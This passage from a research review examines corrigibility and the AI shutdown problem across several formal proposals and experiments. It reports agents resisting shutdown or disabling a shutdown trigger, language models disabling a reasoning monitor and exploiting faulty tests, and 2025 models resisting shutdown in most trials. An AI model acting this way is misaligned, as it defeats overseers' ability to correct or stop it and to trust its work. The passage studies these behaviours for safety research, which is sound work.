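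Nayebi proves that, in a single round, such an agent always waits for the person, whatever each side knows and however often the person errs. Value hypotheses affect only the task utility, so deleting the correct hypothesis can't stop the agent from asking. But the person then has to catch the resulting mistake. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and proves a benefit only for cases where the person reliably vetoes bad actions and shutting down is harmless on average.

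If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly, the probability of a violation in one round is at most proportional to the error. The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Its conditions on the weights can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/11, so the agent must value a reward one step ahead at less than an eleventh of an immediate one. The bound also grows so quickly with time that, at $\gamma = 0.09$, one of its factors is about 2.8 billion after ten rounds. The theorem is therefore of little use for agents that plan far ahead. A sign error in the approval utility would defeat the design even in one round.

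### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from almost any goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. In one example, an agent's goal is to reach a target, but the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. The values in the table are illustrative and include a small bonus of 0.1 for accepting requests.

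| Plan | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, then go | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent presses the button first. The transformation lets the agent refuse requests without penalty and scores each plan by how well it would turn out if the agent did refuse. Under this scoring, pressing the button only wastes time. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks.

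The agent receives this score when it chooses the action, before the action has any effect, and ignores later rewards. It therefore has no reason to protect its goal from future changes. Hudson proves that, until someone requests a change, the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal.

Hudson gave three language models coding tasks, some of which could be completed only by exploiting faulty tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the instructions described the transformed goal. With those instructions, they still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, so they were easier to stop but no more honest. The experiment used only prompts, and training a model on the transformed goal might work better or worse.

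Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent doesn't propose its plan and wait. If it has deleted the keepsakes hypothesis, it starts emptying the attic at once, and the owner has to notice in time to stop it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests a change.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposed agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. It would rather collect three coins than two in an hour, but has no preference between an hour with two coins and a day with a hundred. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to resist shutdown and run longer. This differs from valuing the two outcomes equally, because an agent that did so would prefer whichever one gained an extra coin, while this agent would still have no preference.

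*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The reward encourages an agent to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as it can in whichever it gets. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Neutral agents give up benefits that take longer to obtain. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a longer one yields a hundred. An ordinary agent takes the longer run, while a neutral one picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could offer any number of coins. Hudson adds that the approach doesn't fully ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

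Thorstad doubts that designers need to accept this trade-off. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that an agent can prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks, just as a dog that wants to eat something it has found may still drop it on command. A request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. This reply is plausible for an agent that cares what people want, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty robot, which takes every request into account and still sees no reason to stop.

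Tests also suggest that the wording of a request affects whether language models accept shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. These experiments measured obedience to instructions, so they don't show whether uncertainty about values makes a model more willing to stop.

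### Combining uncertainty with priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that none of these three is enough on its own. They keep the off-switch game's conclusion that an AI helping an imperfect person must represent its uncertainty about what that person wants. They then add incomplete preferences, which they attribute to the person rather than to the agent, as Thornley does.

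Someone may be unable to rank a job near their parents against a better one abroad. If a system forces them to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to the AI, which weakens its reason to defer to them. The same answers also mislead a learner that rules out any hypothesis an answer contradicts. It rules out every hypothesis that strictly ranks the two jobs, even though the person made no mistake. Letting people say they can't compare two options would avoid both problems.

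"Non-Archimedean" in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper means that some values outweigh others infinitely. They let the value of shutting down depend on what the person has just said, and rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. Nayebi's ordering is similar but uses large finite weights.

Their case is convincing for an AI whose only aim is to satisfy preferences it has to learn. It doesn't establish that every corrigible AI needs uncertainty about values, since neither Nayebi's agent nor Hudson's does. Both agents accept correction, but they are no better at recognizing when they need it. An agent that still gives some weight to the keepsakes hypothesis can ask about the boxes before touching them, while a merely obedient agent depends on the owner to remember that the boxes are there.
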